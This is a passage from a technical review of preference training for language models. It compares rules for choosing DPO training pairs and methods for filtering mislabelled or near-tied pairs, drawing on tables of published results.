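Preference training narrows the range of responses. The best policy for the RLHF objective weights each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the policy is equally likely to begin its bread answer with the starch or with advice about the freezer, and the judge scores the first version higher by 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the first becomes $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as the second, and the split moves from 50/50 to 88/12. If three rounds each reached their optimum and reset the reference model to the new policy, the split would be 99.8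 to 0.2. Real rounds stop earlier, but a judge's slight preference can still remove a good kind of answer.

Candidates become even more alike when the reward model always labels the same pair the same way. The DPO loss on that pair keeps falling as the implicit margin grows, even if the two responses' scores barely differ. Training on it narrows the policy, so the next round's candidates have more in common and the judge has less to compare.

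A model's responses can become less varied without fewer of them being useful. The Olmo team found that DPO lowered the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, but the model solved a larger share of competition mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts. The lost variety may have been mostly wrong answers. This may not hold for open-ended prompts, where many different answers can be right.

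Raising the temperature can only partly restore the range. If the choice between the two bread answers depends on a single word, sampling at a temperature of 2 brings the split back from 88/12 to 73/27. The higher temperature also makes every other unlikely word more probable, including wrong ones.

Adding responses from other models increases variety without that drawback. Li and Khashabi drew half of their data from the policy and half from an existing dataset, and kept the total number of pairs the same.

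| Policy and dataset | Off-policy only | On-policy only | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mix won in all four cases. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the Tülu results, and the average for Llama is about 3.0. They suggest that the mix did better because it is more varied, since on-policy responses often share the same opening while the existing datasets draw on many models. Win rates cannot confirm that explanation. Developers who use a mix to keep later rounds varied should also sample several responses per prompt from the trained policy and check how often they open the same way or make the same points.

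## Choosing which two responses to pair

Eight responses to one prompt can form 28 different pairs. Researchers have recommended nearly every kind, from the pair with the widest reward gap to the pair that the policy separates least. To compare these recommendations, suppose that a policy writes eight responses, A to H, after one round of training, and a reward model scores them. Each response also has an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio of policy to reference model. The difference between two responses' implicit rewards is the pair's implicit margin.

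| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 7.9 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Implicit reward | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.5 | 1.1 | 0.35 |

Each of the four rules chooses a different pair. For each pair, the table also shows how often a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula would agree with the pair's order, and the pair's weight in the DPO gradient.

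| Rule | Chosen / rejected | Reward gap | Implicit margin | Labeller agrees | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | B / F | 7.1 | 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.02 |
| Best of all against lowest of the first five | B / C | 3.0 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.18 |
| Smallest implicit margin | A / H | 0.3 | 0.05 | 57% | 0.49 |
| Largest product of reward gap and weight | D / C | 2.3 | 0.8 | 91% | 0.31 |

The pair B and F has the most reliable label, but it has almost no weight because the policy already separates the two responses so well. The label for A and H is only slightly more likely to be right than a random guess, though that pair has nearly the full starting weight of one half.

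If the developers reset the reference model to the current policy, all eight implicit rewards become zero. All 28 pairs then tie under the smallest-margin rule, so its choice is effectively random. Every pair has a weight of one half, so the product rule also picks B and F. The reset doesn't affect the two rules that use only the judge's scores.

### Best against worst

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one works well with five responses per prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it still works as the number of responses increases from 5 to 200. The study trained four models for a single round on UltraFeedback prompts and scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM.

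For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five responses, 46.9% with 20, 43.1% with 200 and, in a further run, 42.0% with 400. The other three models did not clearly decline between five and 200 responses, but they gained little. Of the two trained from base models, Llama 3 8B went from 16.6% to 16.8% and Mistral 7B from 16.0% to 15.9%. Mistral 7B Instruct went from 31.0% to 33.5%.

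To find better pairs in the same pool, the team picked seven of each prompt's 200 responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each model on all 21 possible pairings. The table shows the results with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one.

| Position of the rejected response | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
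|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.5% | 23.8% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| One below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| One above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Two above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

All four models did best when the rejected response was two standard deviations below the mean, although Llama 3 8B Instruct's results varied by no more than half a point for rejected responses between there and the mean. The large losses came from pairing two very good responses, which taught the models almost nothing. With the rejected response fixed at two standard deviations below the mean, moving the chosen response from one standard deviation below the mean to two above it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score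 from 29.6% to 48.2%. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' results on the quality of chosen responses.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm from using the lowest-scored response to overfitting, because training on best-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best results. They also argue that the score gap between the best and worst responses grows with the number of samples until it saturates the sigmoid in the loss. But the loss contains only implicit margins, not the judge's scores, and those margins all start at zero here.

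Another explanation is that many of the lowest-scoring responses may be failures of a different kind, such as answers that break off or ignore the question. Pairs with such responses would be trivial contrasts. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 would be about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, not far below the position that worked best, and a five-point loss seems too large for such a small difference.

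For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the highest-scoring response in the whole pool with the lowest-scoring of five chosen at random. With this rule, results improved for all four models as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, except for a slight fall for Llama 3 8B Instruct after 100. Results with a second reward model also improved before levelling off. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for the response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores were normally distributed, it would average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and would be more than two below about one time in nine. The rule probably still works because results vary little between those two points.

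Avoiding the worst responses requires a pool much larger than five. In the example, the rule misses F only because F was the sixth response. Five random responses out of eight would include F 62.5% of the time, but five out of 200 would include any particular response only 2.5% of the time. Choosing the response closest to two standard deviations below the mean doesn't help in a small pool either. F alone raises the standard deviation of the eight scores to 2.1, which puts the target at 2.9, and F is the closest response to that target.

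### The smallest implicit margin

Scoring every candidate is too expensive when people do the labelling, so Yang, Cui and colleagues (*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, 2024) looked for a way to choose the pair before anyone labels it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, then gave it a first round of DPO on an existing dataset. They kept the fine-tuned model as the reference in later training, so the policy had non-zero implicit margins on its new responses. The policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and the team picked the pair with the smallest margin, the one with the largest, or a random one. A margin has no sign without a label, so "smallest" means closest to zero. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, then labelled the chosen pair in place of a human annotator.

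After one more round, the models trained on the pairs with the smallest margins did best, and those trained on the pairs with the largest did worst. Ranking pairs across the whole dataset instead of within each prompt gave the same order. Adding the remaining 5,000 pairs to the 15,000 with the smallest margins made the model worse.

The policy's implicit margin agreed with PairRM's label on 55.0% of the pairs picked for small margins and 63.1% of those picked for large ones. This confirms that the policy was unsure about the small-margin pairs, but doesn't show whether the labels were right. The main evaluation couldn't show that either, because it used PairRM as the ground truth. A human annotator might reverse a pair like A and H more than 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues added an evaluation by GPT-4, but acknowledge that they ignored how hard different pairs are to label.

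They then ran three rounds, each with 10,000 new prompts. One version took the smallest-margin pair for each prompt and kept the half of those pairs with the smallest margins. The other used random pairs from a random half of the prompts. The random version improved for one or two rounds and then declined, while the small-margin version improved in all three. The small-margin version also beat a single round that used all 30,000 prompts, which suggests that refreshing the responses also helped.

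The same study compared ways of spending a fixed budget over three rounds.

| Prompts per round | Win rate judged by PairRM | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.6% | 13.1% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.4% | 13.5% |

Yang and colleagues recommend spending more in the early rounds, because improving the policy early leads to better responses in later rounds. The argument is plausible, but the differences they report are about as large as the sampling error on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

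Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied a small-margin rule to four datasets that already had labels. They computed the margins with a Llama 3 8B model that had been through several rounds of DPO, kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, and trained a different model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, on them. On all four datasets, length-controlled win rates were 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%, and matched or beat those from the full data. The rule worked less well for training reward models. On one dataset, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with the selected pairs.

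When pairs are labeled, a margin has a sign, which is negative if the scoring model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by this signed value, with the most negative margins at the top. They argue on theoretical grounds that pairs with margins near zero are the most uncertain and so the most informative, but this argument assumes that margins are not negative. As stated, their rule selects the pairs whose scores most strongly contradict their labels, so its results are only weak evidence for choosing uncertain pairs.

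### Large margins

Other researchers have found the opposite, that pairs with large margins teach the most. Most of them start with one labelled pair per prompt and decide which pairs to keep. In *Less is More*, Deng and colleagues combine each pair's reward gap with its implicit margin under their small DPO-trained model. They map each margin onto a scale from 0 to 1 by clipping extreme values, and treat the result as the probability that the label is right. For two sources with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the combined probability is

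$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, assuming that the sources are independent and that neither response is favored at the start. Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.2 give only 0.69. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if both sources support its label.

The team used this rule and several simpler ones to select 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4.

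| Pairs selected | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest reward gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Largest implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Highest combined probability | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
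| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with a reward gap or an implicit margin near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets. Choosing pairs for a large value of only one of these measures was also unreliable. Pairs with the largest implicit margins gave poor results on summaries, and those with the largest reward gaps did slightly worse than random pairs on dialogue. Only the rule combining both measures was near the top on all three datasets.

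Deng and colleagues also ran three rounds of DPO with 20,000 prompts in each. The policy wrote several responses per prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. One version trained on all 20,000 pairs and the other on the 5,000 with the highest combined probability. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | Llama 3 8B, all pairs | Llama 3 8B, selected quarter | Llama 3 8B Instruct, all pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct, selected quarter |
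|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 16.4% | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 23.8% | 42.5% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 32.3% | 44.5% | 48.5% |

The advantage of selection was larger in the third round than in the first for both models. But the team did not train a version on a random quarter of the pairs, so part of the advantage could come from fewer training steps. In their single-round experiments on two datasets, training on a random tenth of the data worked about as well as training on all of it in one case and clearly worse in three, so fewer steps are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

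Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also recommend filtering pairs by reward gap. They calculate that a reward model's measured loss is closer to its expected value when the gaps are larger and more consistent, and they extend the result to DPO.

### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Large margins may also help because they mark the pairs that a model is able to learn from. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by splitting a dataset in half, training a model with DPO on each half, and recording its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this for three random splits, so each pair was measured three times. The DPO loss rises as the signed implicit margin falls, so the hardest pairs are those whose labels contradict what the model learned from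 the rest of the data. The ranking was stable, with four models of 2B to 9B parameters learning a set of test pairs in much the same order across runs with different data and random seeds.

Training on only the easier half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B from 15.1% to 27.1%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 18.2% to 24.9%. Shuffling the easy half gave similar results, so presenting the pairs from easy to hard mattered little. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain in raw win rate came from longer responses. They chose the 50% cut-off after seeing results on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

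Larger models could use a larger share of the data. With Qwen 2.5 models and a dataset of 7,000 pairs, the 3B model performed best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14B model on the easiest 81%. This is the main evidence that some pairs exceed a model's capacity, and it suggests that developers should measure difficulty again when they switch to a larger model.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are not mainly labelling errors, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. That test can rule out only a very high error rate. If 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 70% wrong. The hard pairs could still include many errors and near-ties, along with pairs too subtle for the model.

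In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an oracle reward model, whose scores are correct by definition, and counted pairs with large reward gaps as easy. Easier pairs gave better results for reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, particularly with smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or exceeded training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. If the oracle also decided the labels, none of the harder pairs was mislabelled, so removing errors can't fully explain the advantage of easy pairs. The advantage persisted when the team added noise to the reward estimates.

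### Random pairs

Selecting pairs takes computation, so a rule has to beat random choice by enough to justify it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active learning rule, which tries to pick the most informative pairs before labelling. The policy kept generating new responses as it trained. The active rule first selected the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The team tested policies of 1.7B to 7B parameters with several judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5.

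The active rule did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and it did worse for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and training also took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work.

Gemma 2B was an exception when the team trained it to avoid harmful responses. Random pairs lowered its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while the active rule left it almost unchanged. The standard deviations with random pairs were 15.9 and 14.1 points, which suggests that accuracy collapsed in some runs and fell little in others. The active rule never produced a meaningfully higher win rate than random pairs, but it may still be worth the extra time for a small, fragile model.

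The experiment does not test the small-margin rule. The active rule picks the pairs with the largest margins, and such pairs did worse than random ones in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In the example, the active rule would pick B and F, a pair with a weight of 0.02.

When a reward model can score every candidate with little compute, pairing the best and worst responses can still work better than pairing two at random. Xiao and colleagues included a version with only two responses per prompt, which is the same as labelling a random pair. For Llama 3 8B Instruct it reached 31.9%, compared with 45.2% for the best and worst of five. The difference was 9.0 points for Mistral 7B Instruct, 5.9 for the Llama base model and 0.9 for the Mistral one. One reason is that the best and worst of five are further apart in score. If scores are normally distributed, they differ by 2.3 standard deviations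 on average, compared with 1.1 for two random responses.

### Reward gap times gradient weight

The product rule comes from GAP-DPO, a method for adapting a model to individual users' writing styles. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derived it in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* by asking how much one DPO step on a pair would raise the average score of the policy's responses.

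Let $q_w$ and $q_l$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ the gradients of their log-probabilities. For responses sampled from a model close to the current policy, the pair's estimate of the direction that raises the average score is $q_wg_w+q_lg_l$. The DPO step is $\beta\,\sigma(-z)(g_w-g_l)$. The expected improvement is proportional to the dot product of the two:

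$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\big[q_w(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l)+q_l(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2)\big].$$

Computing these gradients for every pair would be too expensive. Jin and colleagues assume that the two gradients have the same squared length $C$ and are perpendicular, so that $g_w\cdot g_l=0$. The expression then reduces to

$$C\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(q_w-q_l).$$

Since $C$ and $\beta$ are the same for every pair, the rule picks the pair with the largest product of weight and reward gap. In the example, D and C score 0.31 × 2.3 = 0.71, B and C score 0.55, and B and F score only 0.17 because the policy already separates them. The subtraction of margins that Huang and colleagues proposed also favors pairs that have a large reward gap but that the policy has not yet learned to separate.

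The assumption of perpendicular gradients is least accurate for similar responses. Two responses with the same opening share part of their gradient. If $g_w\cdot g_l=\rho C$, the expected improvement is multiplied by $1-\rho$, so at $\rho=0.9$ a step on the pair would achieve only a tenth of the improvement predicted by the rule. The rule doesn't include the distance between responses, so it can overestimate how much such pairs help.

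It also gives a high score to pairs on which the policy and the judge confidently disagree, whichever is wrong. The mislabelled Zulu pair has a reward gap of 6.2. At a DPO margin of −5.5, it would score almost 6.2, far above any pair in the example. Deng and colleagues' rule would reject this pair because the implicit margin contradicts the label.

Jin and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 2 7B with abstracts, product reviews, news headlines and book reviews. The model generated ten candidates for each prompt. The score was ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a text shares with a reference, here the text the user wrote. The table shows ROUGE-1, the share of single words in common, on a scale from 0 to 1.

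| Pair selection | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest against lowest implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Largest reward gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| Largest product of reward gap and weight | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Most of the gain came from using the score instead of the policy's own implicit reward. Multiplying by the weight added a little for headlines and almost nothing elsewhere. Generating and selecting new pairs after every pass over the data was not clearly better than doing so once. It is still unclear whether the weight matters more in later rounds of general preference training, where margins can be large.

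### Why the results seem to conflict

The studies rank different quantities at different stages, which explains much of the disagreement.

| Study | What the team ranked | Before or after labelling | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Rewards of responses to one prompt | After | A very good response against a moderately poor one |
| Yang and colleagues | The policy's own implicit margin | Before | Margins closest to zero |
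| Qi and colleagues | Another model's implicit margin | After | The lowest margins, including negative ones |
| Deng and colleagues | Reward gap and a small model's implicit margin | After | Both large |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss of models trained on the other half of the data | After | The easier half |
| Wibisono and colleagues | An oracle's reward gap | After | Large gaps |
| Oh and colleagues | The policy's own implicit margin | Before | Largest margins no better than random pairs |
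| Jin and colleagues | Reward gap times weight | After | The largest product |

The effect of a large implicit margin depends on which model it comes from. Yang and colleagues computed margins with the policy they were about to train further, against the same reference model, so a pair with a large correct margin started the next round with little weight. Gao and colleagues computed margins with separate models and then trained a fresh policy, for which every pair began with a weight of one half. Their large margins marked pairs that were learnable and consistent with the rest of the data, but that the fresh policy had not yet learned. The single-round experiments in *Less is More* worked the same way.

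Labelling a pair gives its margin a sign, which is positive if the policy and the judge agree on the order and negative if they disagree. Suppose the largest unlabelled margins in a dataset are all about 4, and the policy orders 63% of those pairs correctly, as it did in Yang and colleagues' data. After labelling, each correctly ordered pair has a weight of 0.02 and each of the others has a weight of 0.98, so the 37% on which the policy and the judge disagree make up about 97% of the total weight. Choosing the largest margins before labelling therefore trains the policy mostly on disagreements, while choosing the largest positive margins after labelling excludes them.

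The best reward gap between two paired responses depends on the pool they come from. Wibisono and colleagues found that the easiest pairs in a dataset, those with the widest gaps, were best. *Finding the Sweet Spot* found that pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses out of 200 to one prompt was often a poor choice. Most datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, so even their widest gaps seldom involve the worst response out of hundreds. Very small gaps gave poor results in both studies.

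Pairs of nearly equal responses look more useful for training when the same model labels the pairs and judges the trained model. PairRM did both in Yang and colleagues' main evaluation, so even its arbitrary preferences were scored as quality. If a different model were the judge, many of the same labels would be noise.

None of this explains Qi and colleagues' results. They ranked pairs by signed margin after labelling and found that those with the lowest margins helped slightly, whereas Deng and colleagues found that those with the most negative margins did great damage. Both teams included UltraFeedback, but their scoring models, trained models and numbers of pairs differed. Neither study isolates the cause of the disagreement, but the damage in one was much larger than the benefit in the other, so selecting pairs with strongly negative margins is a risky default.

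*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some direct evidence for choosing pairs with a moderate implicit margin. The team estimated each pair's influence by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on a separate validation set. They then sorted 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training small Qwen and Llama models on each third. Training on the lowest third worsened performance on test pairs. With the highest third, the test loss fell and then rose as the models overfitted to a narrow set of pairs. Only the middle third brought steady improvement. Influence rose with the implicit margin, so the pairs in the middle third tended to have moderate margins, similar to the semi-hard negatives that face recognition researchers settled on. Zhang and colleagues also found that a pair that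 helps one model can harm another, so a ranking made for one policy may not suit the next.

### Evidence from later rounds

Only two of these studies compare selection rules over successive rounds, and both stopped after three rounds. Yang and colleagues found that pairs with small margins kept improving the model after random pairs had stopped doing so, using a fixed reference model and a judge whose verdicts were correct by definition. Deng and colleagues found that the advantage of large margins grew over the rounds, with GPT-4 as a separate judge at the end. Their small scoring model was trained only before the first round, so its margins did not reflect what the policy had learned since. Oh and colleagues used fresh responses throughout training but compared only the final models. None of these teams measured how the reward gap changed from round to round, so their results don't show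 which rule works best as responses converge.

A simple calculation suggests that a pairing rule can offset only a little of that convergence. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution on the Bradley-Terry scale. With a standard deviation of 2, the best and worst of five responses are about 4.7 apart, and a labeller would agree with their order 99% of the time. If later rounds reduce the standard deviation to 0.2, the gap falls to about 0.47 and agreement to 61%. Pairing the best of 200 with the worst of five would widen the gap to 0.78 and raise agreement to 69%, but would require sampling 40 times as many responses.

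## Removing mislabelled and nearly tied pairs

Whatever pairing rule developers use, some rejected responses will be at least as good as the chosen ones. These false rejections correspond to false negatives in retrieval. Some come from near-ties, and others from mislabelled pairs, where the judge picked a clearly worse response.

Published datasets also contain such pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In most task categories, the rejected response got the higher score in a non-negligible share of pairs, although some of these disagreements may be errors in the reward model's scoring.

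### Random and systematic errors

A judge's random errors favour no particular kind of response, so they push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out as the data grow. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing some of a reward model's training labels with random ones. With a quarter replaced, the model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, which was competitive with training on clean labels. With half replaced it scored 75.7%, and with all replaced 53.2%. Harder comparisons suffered more. When the share of random labels rose from a quarter to a half, the score fell by 3.6 points on ordinary chat and by 10.3 on reasoning.

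This tolerance has a limit. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered performance by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at an error rate of 45% but did harm at 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a fall in the reward gap from 2 to 0.2 raises the error rate from 12% to 45%, so shrinking gaps move the data into the range where added noise lowers performance most.

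Systematic errors favour one kind of response, so they do not cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model will learn these errors from its raters and that policy training can then make them more visible. Its example is a bias that moves the preference between two responses from 50% to 53%. This is a reward difference of only 0.12 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but it can compound over several rounds of training, as in the earlier example of a judge's slight preference between two bread answers.

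A judge's bias also affects the label more when the reward gap is small. Suppose a judge adds a bonus $b$ to the longer response. If the shorter response is better by a true gap $g$, the judge ranks the shorter response first with probability $\sigma(g-b)$. With a bonus of 0.5, this probability is 82% for a gap of 2, 50% for a gap of 0.5 and 43% for a gap of 0.2. If the gap is smaller than the bonus, collecting more labels from this judge makes the wrong ranking more certain.

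Some systematic errors are harmless when a judge compares two responses, because a shift that affects both equally cancels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, consistent shifts in the raters' calibration barely changed the results. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that such shifts did more damage than random noise, but its models had to predict absolute ratings.

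### How accurate judges are on close pairs

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured GPT-5's accuracy as a judge. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, about two thirds of the pairs tied. When asked to compare the responses directly on 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed, it gave a decision 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% on pairs with the smallest gaps in reference score to 94.1% on those with the largest. Direct comparison recovers much of what separate scores miss, but about a third of the labels on the closest pairs are still wrong.

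In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) checked how often judges kept their verdict when the order of two texts was reversed. They used school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, which gave a human measure of the gap in ease between any two.

| Judge | Same verdict, closest quarter of pairs | Same verdict, furthest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% |
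| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% |

When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict, it had nearly always picked whichever text came first.

Brocai and Becker argue that unreliable verdicts on close pairs matter little, because clear pairs largely determine an overall ranking. They would rather have a judge that gets clear pairs right and decides close ones by length than a judge that is reliable only on close pairs. That is sensible for ranking texts but risky for preference training, because once most of a round's pairs are close, such a judge labels most of the data by length.

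### Dropping pairs with small gaps

The filter that needs the least computation uses scores the developers already have. Lin and colleagues proposed this preference-difference filter at the AAAI conference in 2025. Developers train a reward model on all the pairs, compute the difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest differences.

To see whether this difference reflects how reliable a label is, the team had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

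The team then trained Llama 2 7B with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response over the dataset's chosen response.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 53.1% |
| All pairs | 66.8% |
| Random selection (best result, 90% of pairs) | 62.2% |
| Largest differences (best result, 60% of pairs) | 73.6% |

Filtering also helped when Lin and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The three policies they trained did best when the filter kept between 40% and 60% of the pairs, scoring 5 to 11 points higher than with the full data. These gains are somewhat optimistic, because the team reports the best of several cut-offs. Their performance tended to fall when the filter kept less than half the data, and Lin and colleagues think this is because the remaining pairs taught the reward model too simple a preference.

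The filter uses the absolute difference, so it removes near-ties but keeps any pair on which the reward model strongly contradicts the label. A developer who also wants to remove mislabelled pairs needs the signed difference. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a check that averages each pair's signed difference across ten reward models trained on the same data in different orders. An average near zero suggests a weak preference, and a negative average suggests a wrong label. But all ten models learned from the same labels, so they may have learned the same systematic errors.

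### Asking for more judgments

Developers can remove errors caused by position by running the judge twice on each pair, with the order of the responses reversed, and dropping every pair on which it changes its verdict. This doubles the cost of labelling. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, they would lose 34% of the closest pairs in Brocai and Becker's data but only 4% of the furthest. The check doesn't catch errors caused by length, because a judge that favours long responses will pick the longer one both times.

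Developers can also instruct the judge to declare a tie when it finds no real difference between two responses. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that more ties can mean either that the judge is less biased or that it no longer detects real differences. The paper uses test pairs to distinguish these explanations. In some pairs, the responses have the same content but one has added citation-like decoration, so the judge should call a tie. In others, both final answers are correct but one response has better reasoning, so a tie means the judge missed a moderate difference in quality.

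Requiring several judges to agree costs more and helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human answers as the standard. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

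independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0.

Unanimity was more informative. All nine judges agreed on about a third of the items and were right on 90.9% of those, so keeping only the unanimous items removed about two thirds of the data and still left about one in 11 of the remaining labels wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

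Keeping only the pairs on which judges agree improves accuracy less on near-ties. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, this filter would raise accuracy to 69%. With a correlation of 0.39, it raises accuracy to only 64%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that the quality of training data likewise depends on how much the judges' errors overlap, as well as on each judge's accuracy. It also cites a finding that stronger models can make more similar errors, so better judges won't necessarily make a better panel.

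### Sending disputed pairs to people

Human labels cost the most, and people find near-ties hard to judge. Lin and colleagues calculate that if raters are evenly split on a pair, it takes 97 judgments to estimate the split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. People are therefore more useful for catching a judge's systematic errors than for settling every close comparison.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a limited number of human labels to help filter tens of millions of unverified pairs. The team trained a "gold" reward model on human-verified pairs only. They then kept an unverified pair only if the gold model agreed with its label and either a group of language-model judges or the team's best reward model at the time also agreed. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) instead uses human labels to correct the bias in automated ones, and reports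 better results than simply mixing the two.

Hard pairs with reliable labels can also improve the judge. To train a judge model, *RightDiff* (2026) first kept only the pairs whose labels a much larger model reproduced. It then selected pairs that the judge got right in two to six of eight attempts, and used 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning. Selecting the hardest pairs before checking their labels would pick out a larger share of mislabelled pairs.

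### Keeping noisy pairs with a different loss

Developers can also keep every pair and change the loss to allow for wrong labels, which requires no extra judgments. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped with the same probability $\epsilon$. If $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed, their loss, called rDPO, is

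$$\ell_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)-\epsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

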